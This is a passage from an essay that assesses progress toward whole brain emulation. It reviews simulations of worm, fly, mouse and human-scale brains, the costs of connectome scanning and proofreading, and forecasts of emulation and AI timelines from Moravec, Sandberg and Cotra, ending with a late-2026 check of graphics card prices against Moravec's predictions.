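3. A second kind of scan, which detects how water moves along nerve fibres, gives the probability that a connection leaving one voxel ends in another.
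4. The program draws individual connections at random from these probabilities. It also draws their strengths and delays at random, and it arranges the neurons inside each voxel according to a standard circuit.

The scans therefore determine roughly how many connections run from one block of the brain to another, but chance determines which neurons they join.

Random wiring saves memory because the computer doesn't have to store it. CerebroSim can keep the starting value of its random number generator and produce the same synapses again each time a neuron fires. In a test on 0.78 per cent of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8 per cent of the usual amount. An emulation couldn't use this method, because a person's synapses depend partly on what that person has learned, and no short formula can regenerate them. The method also requires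 synapses that never change.

Feng and colleagues report that the main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds but do not appear to say how much simulated time it covered, so its speed relative to a living brain is unknown. At 24.44 petaFLOP/s, the run performed about 7 × 10^19 operations. If each simulated second took 10^19 operations, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a human-scale model, the run covered about seven seconds and was 400 times slower than real time. But CerebroSim is event-driven, so each simulated second could plausibly take a hundredth as many operations, in which case the run covered about twelve minutes at a quarter of real-time speed.

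There is little evidence that the network behaves like a brain. Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels, and observe that a network representing a normal brain fires more steadily than one representing epilepsy. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and fMRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow. The synapses don't learn, because Feng and colleagues thought too little was known about learning to set rules for it across a whole brain. The network doesn't contain any person's memories and can't form its own, so running it faster would not bring it closer to a human mind.

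### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

The Blue Brain Project tried to overcome the lack of measured wiring by adding biological detail. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started it in Lausanne in 2005, and in 2009 he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. The European Union then backed his larger Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros. Hundreds of neuroscientists criticised its direction in an open letter in 2014. After a change of leadership, the project put more effort into brain atlases, databases and shared computing tools. It ended in 2023 without producing a simulation that behaved like a human brain.

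Blue Brain produced very detailed models of small parts of a rat's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a recent one, which has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses and covers part of the cortex that handles touch. The team placed model cells of 60 shapes at the densities found in real tissue, then tuned their electrical properties until they fired like cells in laboratory recordings. The software made a synapse wherever the branches of two cells came close enough, then removed synapses until their density matched experimental measurements.

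The model's spontaneous activity was comparable to a living animal's, and its responses to simulated whisker movements had realistic timing. When the team switched off chosen neurons, the model reproduced the results of similar experiments in animals. The whisker test was an odd choice, though, because the model represents a part of the cortex that doesn't specialise in whiskers.

The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised the method of inferring synapses from distance because the resulting model brain is realistically connected only in a statistical sense, and the method can miss any rule that determines which neurons connect. Even a model that matches recorded activity can have the wrong neurons and synapses, because many different combinations of them can produce much the same activity.

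Modellers can find such errors if they keep testing their models against new kinds of data. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. Independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions about wiring. But a later group found that the pattern of electrical currents in the model didn't match recordings from mice. To make them match, the group changed the strength of some connections and added feedback from other areas.

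### The worm after forty years

In 1986, biologists published a map of the connections, or connectome, of the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the work took 15 years. The biologists' computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. The map combined parts of five worms and listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, as well as 600 gap junctions, through which current passes directly from one cell to another. Researchers now have about ten connectomes from individual worms.

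Even so, nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. Critics of brain emulation often make the reasonable objection that if forty years haven't been enough to emulate 300 neurons, emulating the human brain's 86 billion looks hopeless. Schons replies that small animals can be harder to study than large ones. The worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons, and only for minutes.

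This explains the delay fairly well, but it also confirms that a wiring diagram is not enough. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons for 23,433 pairs in the worm's head. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and no simulation of the worm includes them.

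The wiring also varies from worm to worm. Even among worms of the same sex and age, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ, though mostly the same neurons touch one another. Modellers don't yet know how much these differences affect behaviour, but if they matter, a map assembled from five animals may not describe any working worm.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm body that can crawl. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the simulated neurons to the muscles, but none return from the body to the neurons. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, sends signals in both directions. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag.

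BAAIWorm is only a partial copy of a real worm. Its makers checked five model neurons against electrical recordings of real ones and set the others by grouping similar cells. They used an optimisation program, rather than measurements of each synapse, to choose synaptic values that reproduced recorded activity across the network. Many other values might have reproduced it equally well. The model still lacks the worm's other behaviours, such as learning which smells lead to food.

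Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling cells. The networks could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead, at 0.7 seconds per step. Doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. The group assumed that predicting 180 steps ahead, or about two minutes, would require reducing the error ninefold. If the trend continues, that would take nearly five doublings, or about 30 times as much data, from some 8,400 worms.

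### The fly connectome and its predictions

The adult fruit fly has the largest brain for which researchers have a complete and corrected connectome. One map covers a female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Another covers a male's brain and nerve cord, which together contain about 166,000 neurons. Software traced most of the female's neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. An earlier map of about 22,000 fly neurons had taken an estimated 50 to 100 person-years, so the work per neuron fell by about 90 percent or more within a few years.

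Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a working model in 2024. It contains over 127,400 point neurons, and a spike changes the voltage of the next neuron by

W × number of synapses × sign.

The sign is positive if the first neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Other researchers had predicted from the microscope images which of the two each neuron does. W is the same for the whole brain and is the only number that Shiu's group fitted. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times per second would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

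They then activated other taste neurons in the model, and the touch neurons on the antennae that make a fly groom itself. They compared the results with recordings from real flies and with experiments in which they silenced or activated the same neurons in living flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model was right in 91 per cent of 164 predictions. One new finding was that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

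This is the best evidence so far that a connectome can predict what a brain does. Shiu's group could adjust only one number, which left almost no room to fit the model to the experiments, so most of the predictive power must come from the wiring and the signs. It would help to know how many of the 164 results a much simpler rule would also have predicted. Shiu is also a co-author of the report that gives the figure, and the report discloses his part ownership of the company Eon Systems as a competing interest.

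The model covers only a small part of what a fly does. Its neurons are silent until someone activates them, whereas a living brain is always active. It has no gap junctions, and it treats dopamine as simple excitation. It includes 127,400 of some 140,000 neurons, slightly short of the 95 per cent that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a whole brain. It can't learn, and its good predictions about feeding and grooming don't show how well it would predict flight or courtship.

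A different fly model shows how much the wiring matters. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system by repeating the measured wiring of a small region. They then trained the unknown values until the network could detect movement in films. Its neurons developed responses that biologists had already found in real flies. The network did much worse when the researchers altered the wiring or changed which connections excited neurons and which inhibited them.

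Researchers have also built virtual fly bodies, whose realistic behavior can make it easy to overestimate how much of a fly's brain has been simulated. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments and can walk, groom itself and follow a smell around obstacles. Another virtual fly has 67 segments and can walk, fly and turn sharply. But an ordinary artificial neural network trained to imitate recordings of real flies controls the second body, and NeuroMechFly's controllers are also fairly simple. However, NeuroMechFly's developers connected Lappalainen's visual network to the body for a task in which one fly follows another.

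Anyone who claims to have emulated a fly in a virtual body therefore has to show which part of the system produces the behaviour. If a connectome model determines only when the fly walks or feeds, and a trained controller moves the legs, a video of the fly will look the same as if the whole nervous system were simulated. A better test would be to silence the same neuron in the model and in a living fly, and see whether both lose the same ability.

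### Recording living brains

Researchers usually record large numbers of living neurons with calcium imaging, in which a molecule inside each neuron glows when the cell is active. Most large recordings capture only one to 30 images per second, and many neurons fire faster than that. Electrodes can time each spike to the millisecond but record only hundreds or a few thousand neurons at once.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest recordings of single neurons |
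|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Complete, in about ten individuals | About half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with corrections under way in 2025 | About 80 per cent, roughly once per second |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | About the upper third of the brain, 8 to 12 times per second |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent | About a million, or 1.4 per cent, twice per second |
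| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent | Tiny samples in patients |

The zebrafish larva has the most complete recordings because its brain is transparent. In a project involving Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then prepared the same brain for electron microscopy. Schons puts the project's cost at more than $10 million since 2019 and says the team expected to finish the connectome, or wiring diagram, in 2026. It would be the first connectome of a whole vertebrate brain to come with recordings of most of its neurons.

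One group mapped a small part of the fish's brain, about 3,000 brainstem neurons including those that hold the eyes steady, and built a very simple model from the synapse counts. The wiring came from one fish, but the model correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons responded to eye position in 20 others. This suggests that some circuits are similar enough between individuals for a general map to work, at least for basic functions.

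The method doesn't extend to larger brains. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish single cells in a mouse only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Schons calculates that recording every mouse neuron 200 times per second would produce 14 billion measurements per second, and that a human brain would produce 17.2 trillion. Recording a million neurons twice per second produces two million measurements per second, 7,000 times too few for a mouse and over eight million times too few for a person.

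### A cubic millimetre of mouse and of human cortex

An American project called MICrONS has mapped the largest piece of mouse brain so far, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Before slicing the tissue, researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions of 80 minutes each. The imaged block contains about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had checked the outgoing fibres of more than 1,700 neurons, about 1.4 per cent of the total, so most of the map was still unchecked software output.

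Researchers also modeled the same part of the mouse brain without using its wiring. They trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of neural activity recorded while mice watched films. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films, and its artificial neurons came to respond most strongly to the same orientations as the real ones. Such a simulation could be very useful for studying what the visual cortex does, but it offers little help with copying a particular brain.

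The human sample is also a cubic millimetre, from the temporal cortex at the side of the brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and researchers had fully corrected the tracings of only 104 at the time of the 2025 report. Nobody recorded the activity of these neurons before removing the tissue. Researchers can use the sample to study human cells and their connections, but a whole human brain is more than a million times as large, so the sample is far too small to show how one region of the brain works with another.

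Several American teams are now working on larger pieces of mouse brain. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme that includes two projects, each covering about ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. Changes in government funding seem to have affected one project in 2025, though its technical work continued. The other planned to use two microscopes for five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes, but at this project's rate of two for every ten cubic millimetres, it would take 84 to 92.

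### The cost of scanning

Researchers want brain images with voxels about 10 nanometres wide, and a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels of that size. At one byte per voxel, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres needs 0.5 exabytes of storage (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes). A human brain needs 1,000 to 1,400 exabytes, or 1 to 1.4 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures in the summary of their report, but in the full text they assume two bytes per voxel, which doubles the figures.

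One compression method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace. If it worked that well on all the images, the mouse images would fit into about 4 petabytes and the human ones into 8 to 11 exabytes. A laboratory could afford to store the mouse images, but the human ones would still need a very large data centre.

Checking the traced neurons has cost much more than making the images. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of a mouse connectome using the methods of the time. According to Schons, it put imaging at $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and the whole job could take up to 17 years. Schons's own figure is about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would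 make the total $70 billion.

Methods have improved quickly since then. Schons thinks that three of them together could reduce the cost of a mouse connectome to about $100 million and the time to about five years:

- **Expansion microscopy** soaks tissue in a polymer that swells, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve details that once required electrons. One team enlarged mouse cortex about 16 times and imaged a million cubic micrometres (a thousandth of a cubic millimetre) in 6.5 hours.
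- **Protein barcodes** give each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up as different colours. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, used 18 proteins and found that software traced neurons eight times as accurately as with a single colour.
- **PATHFINDER**, a program from Google Research, has learned from thousands of corrected neurons what a real one looks like, and rejects implausible connections between fragments. It reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

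These results are impressive, but they come from small samples, and scaling them up is still a large job. At the expansion team's rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, so finishing in five years would take about 74 microscopes. With PATHFINDER, about 67,200 cubic micrometres can be proofread per hour, so a whole mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of computing, the cost is modest. If a person has to be present, they amount to several thousand years of full-time work, which is still far less than proofreading took before.

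Expansion microscopy can also supply some of the chemical information that electron microscopes miss, because researchers can stain particular proteins in the expanded tissue. One group has located more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues hope such labels will help modellers infer how a neuron behaves from its structure, a problem that a cheap connectome would not solve by itself.

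The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mapping a human connectome for a billion dollars would require about one cent per neuron. Schons extrapolates from the mouse to about a hundred billion dollars for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one. Elsewhere in the essay, he budgets only tens of billions for the first complete human emulation, which has to include a connectome. That optimistic budget therefore depends on scanning becoming several times cheaper than he expects from current methods. At PATHFINDER's present rate, checking one human brain would take about 18 billion hours.

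## How a requirement is turned into a date

A forecaster can turn a requirement into a date by plotting computing speed against time. The requirement is a horizontal line, the speed that a chosen budget buys is a rising curve, and the forecast is the year in which they cross. Carlsmith sketches the classic forecasts by Moravec and Kurzweil in this form. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, calls this the intersection method and credits the philosopher Toby Ord with suggesting it for whole brain emulation, though Moravec had been comparing the computing power of brains with the falling cost of computing since the 1970s.

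If the doubling time stays constant, a formula replaces the graph:

years until the crossing = doubling time × log2(requirement / current supply).

Here log2 of a number is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number, so log2(8) is 3.

In the 1990s, Bostrom worked through an example starting from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Computers had to become 67 times as fast to reach Moravec's estimate of 10^14, or about six doublings. That takes six years if speed doubles every year and nine if it doubles every 18 months, and Bostrom gave the range as 2004 to 2008. His upper estimate for the brain, 10^17, needs sixteen doublings. The formula gives 2014 or 2022, but he wrote 2015 or 2024.

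Those dates are for the world's fastest computer, and Bostrom thought AI researchers might wait up to another decade to use one as fast. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or after about 2012, so by his own account it could not support his two later dates.

### How much an error matters

Small errors in the requirement change the date only slightly. If the true figure is ten times the estimate, computers reach it 3.3 doublings later than predicted, or five years at an 18-month doubling time. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by much more than a factor of ten. Carlsmith's range for modelling the brain's signals, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, covers four orders of magnitude.

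| Error in the requirement | Doublings | Delay if doubling takes 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 10^4 times | 13.3 | 13 years | 20 years | 33 years |
| 10^7 times | 23.3 | 23 years | 35 years | 58 years |

The last row matters for emulation because, in the 2008 roadmap, a model that tracks small molecules needs ten million times as much processing power as a spiking network.

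An error in the doubling time shifts the predicted date more when more doublings remain. Changing the doubling time from 18 to 30 months adds one year per doubling, so a target six doublings away is delayed by six years and a target twenty doublings away by twenty years. The formula also fails if the doubling time changes along the way. Kurzweil's curves speed up and reach any requirement sooner, while a curve that levels off below the requirement never reaches it.

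Spending a thousand times as much brings the date forward by about ten doublings, or 15 years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a computer as powerful as a brain to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. That 10,000-fold drop in price takes 13.3 doublings, or about 20 years at the same rate, which matches the gap between his dates.

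A team can also lower the requirement by running its model slowly. At a hundredth of real-time speed, a model needs a hundredth of the processing, which brings the date forward by ten years at an 18-month doubling time. Sandberg mentions this option but leaves it out of his model. Running slowly saves processing but not memory, because a slow emulation still has to store every synapse. The LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end graphics chips, mainly because its synapses would fill three to five petabytes of memory. Running that emulation at half speed would free very few of the chips.

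### Moravec's sequence of dates

Moravec made several forecasts over a quarter of a century and later listed them. The table gives the requirement and the kind of machine on which he based each one.

| When he made it | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A crash project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories spent | In about twenty years |
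| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The 1974 plan was to connect a million single-chip computers, each doing about a million operations per second. Moravec expected researchers to evolve the algorithms on the machine as it grew. By the end of the decade he could see that nobody would pay for an Apollo project in AI, and by the mid-1980s he thought even a dedicated supercomputer unlikely. His accounts are not fully consistent. In 2004 he remembered the 1988 machine as costing $10,000, but the book gives $1,000 for 2030. He also wrote "in the 2020s" in his 1998 paper and later said about 2030.

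The formula explains most of the shift from 1984 to 2030, which could otherwise suggest that the goal is always a few decades away. Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec raised the requirement a hundredfold and cut the budget from a few billion dollars to a thousand dollars. If "a few" means three, the two changes add about 28 doublings. His 1974 chart showed the cost of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade, or halving every 18 months. At that rate, 28 doublings take 42 years, which moves the date from 1984 to 2026.

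Moravec was therefore fairly consistent about hardware and changed his mind mostly about who would pay for it. That consistency doesn't make his early forecasts right, because nobody spent the billions on hardware that would have shown whether the algorithms followed.

In the essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec estimated that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times less powerful than a human brain and expected the gap to close in two or three decades "at the present pace". A millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, so two decades fits the yearly doubling he saw in the 1990s, and three decades fits a doubling every 18 months. Ten years later, he still expected it to take another 20 or 30 years. Grace (2015) quotes him saying in 2009 that reductions in cost and size had "abated" since 1990, although she knew of no evidence of a slowdown. By then a home computer did about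 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain, so his new range implies a doubling every 18 to 27 months.

### Sandberg's model of emulation

Moravec's dates are for computers. Sandberg wanted a date for a working emulation, so he added the other things that a project would need. His 2014 model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random and then looks at the spread of the answers. He generated 100,000 scenarios from five inputs:

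1. The level of detail varies around detailed electrophysiology, the region that participants in the 2007 emulation workshop favoured, with a spread of about one level. Each level implies a processing requirement.
2. The budget for computing lies between $1 million and $1 billion, with equal chances for each tenfold step in that range.
3. Price-performance follows an S-curve. Sandberg fitted a new one in each scenario to a random resample of historical data from Koh and Magee, so every scenario has its own version of Moore's law and its own ceiling.
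4. Serious work on scanning begins at a random time within 30 years. It then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
5. Work on turning a scan into a running model begins at the same time, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg found this the hardest part to estimate.

The budget and the price-performance curve determine the year in which a project can afford the hardware. The emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so the date depends on whichever is ready last.

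The median date is 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. The chance of an emulation before 2040 is 2.4 per cent. Hardware arrives last in 56 per cent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

These percentages leave out the scenarios in which emulation never happens. In 20 per cent of all scenarios, computing levels off before any project can afford the hardware. Including those scenarios lowers the chance of an emulation by 2064 from 50 to 40 per cent. The lower figure still assumes that someone can in principle work out how to turn a scan into a model, which Sandberg took for granted because he could not estimate its probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a 50 per cent chance of emulation by 2064 without stating these conditions. It also credits the figure to the 2008 roadmap,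 which appeared six years before Sandberg's model.

Sandberg ran the model again with different assumptions about hardware. One version used data from the economist William Nordhaus, and another replaced the S-curves with exponential curves that never level off.

| Hardware trend | Quarter of dates before | Median | Quarter of dates after | Hardware never good enough | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
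| S-curves, Koh and Magee's data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| S-curves, Nordhaus's data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% | Hardware 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
| Exponentials | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | Never the case | Usually hardware |

Emulation is less likely overall with Nordhaus's data, although the estimated date is five years earlier. About half of the scenarios based on those data never reach emulation, so the total chance by 2074 is 37 per cent, lower than the other dataset gives for 2064. The exponential curves give the latest dates, even though they have no ceiling, because they follow the slower long-run trend, whereas the S-curves reflect the faster growth after 2000.

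Using other data and curves moves the median by half a century and makes neuroscience, rather than hardware, the usual obstacle, so Sandberg's claim that they "do not change the conclusions drastically" is hard to accept. All three versions do support his broader conclusion that an emulation in the near future is very unlikely, and that once it becomes possible, the odds can rise from negligible to substantial within a few decades.

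The middle 90 per cent of the hardware scenarios for 2100 range from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3 × 10^46 MIPS per dollar. The upper figure is 3 × 10^52 operations per second for one dollar, while one of the physical limits Sandberg cites allows a kilogram of matter to process about 10^50 bits per second. Scenarios that high can't happen, but they affect the arrival date less than they affect what follows it.

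To study what would follow the first working emulation, Sandberg calculated how many emulations $1 million could run on the day it works. If hardware arrives last, the money would run between a thousandth of an emulation and one. If neuroscience or scanning arrives last, computers will have become cheaper in the meantime, and in a quarter of those scenarios the money would run several billion emulations or more. He didn't know how seriously to take the extreme cases. A shortage of electricity might prevent some of them, because most of his scenarios use more power per emulation than a living brain does, and a few need more than the whole world generated. The model ignores the cost of that power.

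He warned readers to treat the predictions very cautiously, since the inputs were largely "the author's own guesses". Two of the guesses already look doubtful. He left out memory because he expected computers to have enough of it long before they had enough processing power, but Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory the more serious problem. He also expected researchers to move from small exploratory scans to industrial scanning of whole brains between 2014 and 2044, with an average of 2029. If that move has not begun by late 2026, the average start becomes about 2035, which delays scanning and neuroscience by six years.

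### Trends in data

A forecaster can also extend the trends in brain research. Igarashi (2025), in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, combines trends in supercomputers with trends in classifying cell types, mapping connections and recording activity. He estimates that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be feasible around 2034 and one of a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. He says only that a simulation of the human brain will probably come later than 2044.

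A marmoset has about nine times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has about 140 times as many as a marmoset. If each ninefold increase kept taking ten years, a rough estimate for a human simulation would be the mid-2060s. Igarashi is forecasting simulations, and he wrote that nobody had achieved a human one by 2024 because both computing power and measurements were insufficient. By a human simulation, he must therefore mean something more faithful than the Fudan network, which already had 86 billion model neurons.

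Recording gives a much later date than computing does. Schons estimates that the number of measurements researchers can take from single neurons each second has grown a thousandfold in 40 years, or doubled every four years. He estimates that the best optical recordings measure a million neurons about 20 times per second. Following every neuron in a mouse would require a 700-fold improvement, or 9.5 doublings, which takes about 38 years by the formula. Following every neuron in a person would require an 860,000-fold improvement, or nearly 20 doublings, which takes about 79 years. If the starting rate were only twice per second, each would take about 13 years longer. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) extends a similar trend and gives between two decades and a century for the mouse.

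The formula is less reliable for recording neural activity than for computers. Faster cameras don't stop light from scattering in brain tissue, so progress may require a different method. But an emulation may not need complete recordings if researchers learn to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Igarashi's date of 2034 for a mouse simulation is plausible only if the simulation doesn't need complete recordings.

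### From running a brain to training one

For machines that match people without copying a brain, machine learning changed the method most, because training a program takes far more computation than running it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained by playing nearly five million games of Go against itself.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around this point. She used estimates of the computing needed to run a brain-sized system, including Carlsmith's, to estimate the total number of operations needed to train one. Her horizontal line is therefore an amount of computation, not a speed. The rising curve is how much computation the largest project could afford as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The line also falls over time as researchers find more efficient algorithms.

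According to *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page about discussions on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra estimates that running the finished program takes about 10^16 FLOP/s, but training it takes around 10^33 operations. That is as much computation as running the program for three billion years. A person who learns for 30 years at 10^16 operations per second uses only about 10^25 operations. If machines could learn as efficiently as people, the training requirement would fall by eight orders of magnitude, or 27 doublings.

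Nobody knew which comparison was right, so Cotra spread her probabilities over several "biological anchors". They ranged from the computation a brain does as a person grows up, about 10^24 operations, to the computation done by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history of animals, about 10^41. The ends of that range are 56 doublings apart, or 85 years at 18 months per doubling. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

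Under Cotra's approach, one explanation for why powerful computers did not bring human-level AI by 2010 is that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a mind but not to train one. The wiki page is a little unfair to him, because 2010 was his date for a $10 million supercomputer and he gave 2030 for a cheap one. At an 18-month doubling time, the difference between his estimate of 10^13 and a later one of 10^15 delays the date by ten years, not the few years the page claims.

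The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that training matters but thought Moravec had made a more basic mistake in assuming that a machine needs as much processing power as a brain uses. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect this, because a brain and a computer program can reach the same result in such different ways that the processing power one uses is little guide to how much the other needs. He thought Cotra's training estimates had the same fault.

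This is a strong objection to taking 2050 or 2040 as a prediction, but a weaker one to a more modest use of the method. If the brain shows that a certain amount of computing is enough to run a mind, then once computers have that much, a lack of speed no longer explains why nobody has built one. The brain is much weaker evidence of how much computing is enough for training, because evolution is the only process known to have designed a brain, and the computation it took is at the very top of Cotra's range.

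### Emulation timelines in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts of emulation start with small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says models of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade. Schons expects a well-validated model of this kind in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s.

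He calls these dates optimistic. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, so his range for a human emulation runs to the end of the century. He expects the early models to combine data from many individuals, so even a human emulation in the 2040s would not copy any particular person. In May 2026, the Allen Institute also gave three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and "a few decades" for the human brain. Its estimates add little independent support, because it was describing the report that Schons led and an Allen Institute scientist co-wrote.

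The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) are less hopeful. According to its summary of their reasoning, emulations won't come soon and may never come, and if they do, it will probably be in the distant future or after AGI. One respondent cited the Human Brain Project's failure to meet its ambitious goals. The summary adds that AI could bring emulations sooner.

Schons doubts that AI would help much. It might trace neurons and write software far faster than people do, but technicians would still have to fix, stain and image tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can work. If physical work accounts for half of the roughly two decades in his forecast, even an AI that did everything else instantly would save only about ten years.

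*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* accepts that physical steps set the pace but estimates that they take much less time. It expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and then gives a schedule for superintelligent AI with vast resources:

- Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, because cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments.
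- Scanning and emulating at least one mouse, and checking its behaviour, would take two to four months.
- Scanning a human brain would take another two to four months.

The steps mostly have to happen in order, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. The essay treats about a year as the minimum to expect, and its summary allows several years. Finishing the human brain scan within a year would require about 16,000 microscopes of a kind nobody has yet built at the necessary resolution.

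The schedule depends on getting nearly everything right early. If a team discovers after the scan that it missed an important protein, it has to start again with another brain. Testing whether an emulation's personality drifts over a year may also require running it for a long time.

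## How the forecasts have fared by late 2026

The hardware forecasts are the easiest to check, because anyone can look up a computer's price and speed. Moravec expected a $1,000 personal computer to do 10^14 operations per second by about 2030. A single graphics card now reaches that speed, but it costs several thousand dollars.

### What $1,000 buys

The card is the RTX 5090, which Nvidia sells mainly for computer games. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 21,760 processing cores that run at up to 2.41 billion cycles per second. Each core can do a multiplication and an addition per cycle, so the card's peak speed is about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

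This figure is for single precision, which uses 32-bit numbers with about seven significant digits. In double precision, with 64-bit numbers, the hardware database PCSpecChart lists the card at only 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. With 16-bit numbers, CodeSOTA's *RTX 5090* (2026) gives 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Single precision seems fair for testing Moravec's estimate, because he based it on programs that find edges and motion in images, which don't need the sixteen digits of double precision.

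Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in 2025 at $1,999. In mid-November 2026, the cheapest one Tom's Hardware found at a large American retailer cost $6,599 (*Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*, 2026). TechRadar's *This is the cheapest RTX 5090 PC we could find* lists a complete computer with the same card, but no monitor, keyboard or mouse, at $7,609.50. That is 7.6 times Moravec's $1,000 budget, or about 3.8 times if he meant 1998 dollars, which are worth roughly two of today's. For his forecast to come true by the end of 2030, the computer's price has to halve every 17 months on the first reading and every 26 months on the second.

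At its launch price, the card met Moravec's target about five years early for anyone who already owned the rest of the computer. Since then, $1,000 has bought less computing each year. The next card down does about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, according to the specifications in Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5080*. It launched at $999, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* reports that it now costs twice that because manufacturers have turned to supplying AI data centres with chips and memory.

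A shortage doesn't show that the long trend has ended. The chips are as fast as before, and the price of an RTX 5090 fell after reaching $12,000 in October. But Moravec and Kurzweil both extrapolated from falling prices, and neither allowed for AI companies outbidding other buyers.

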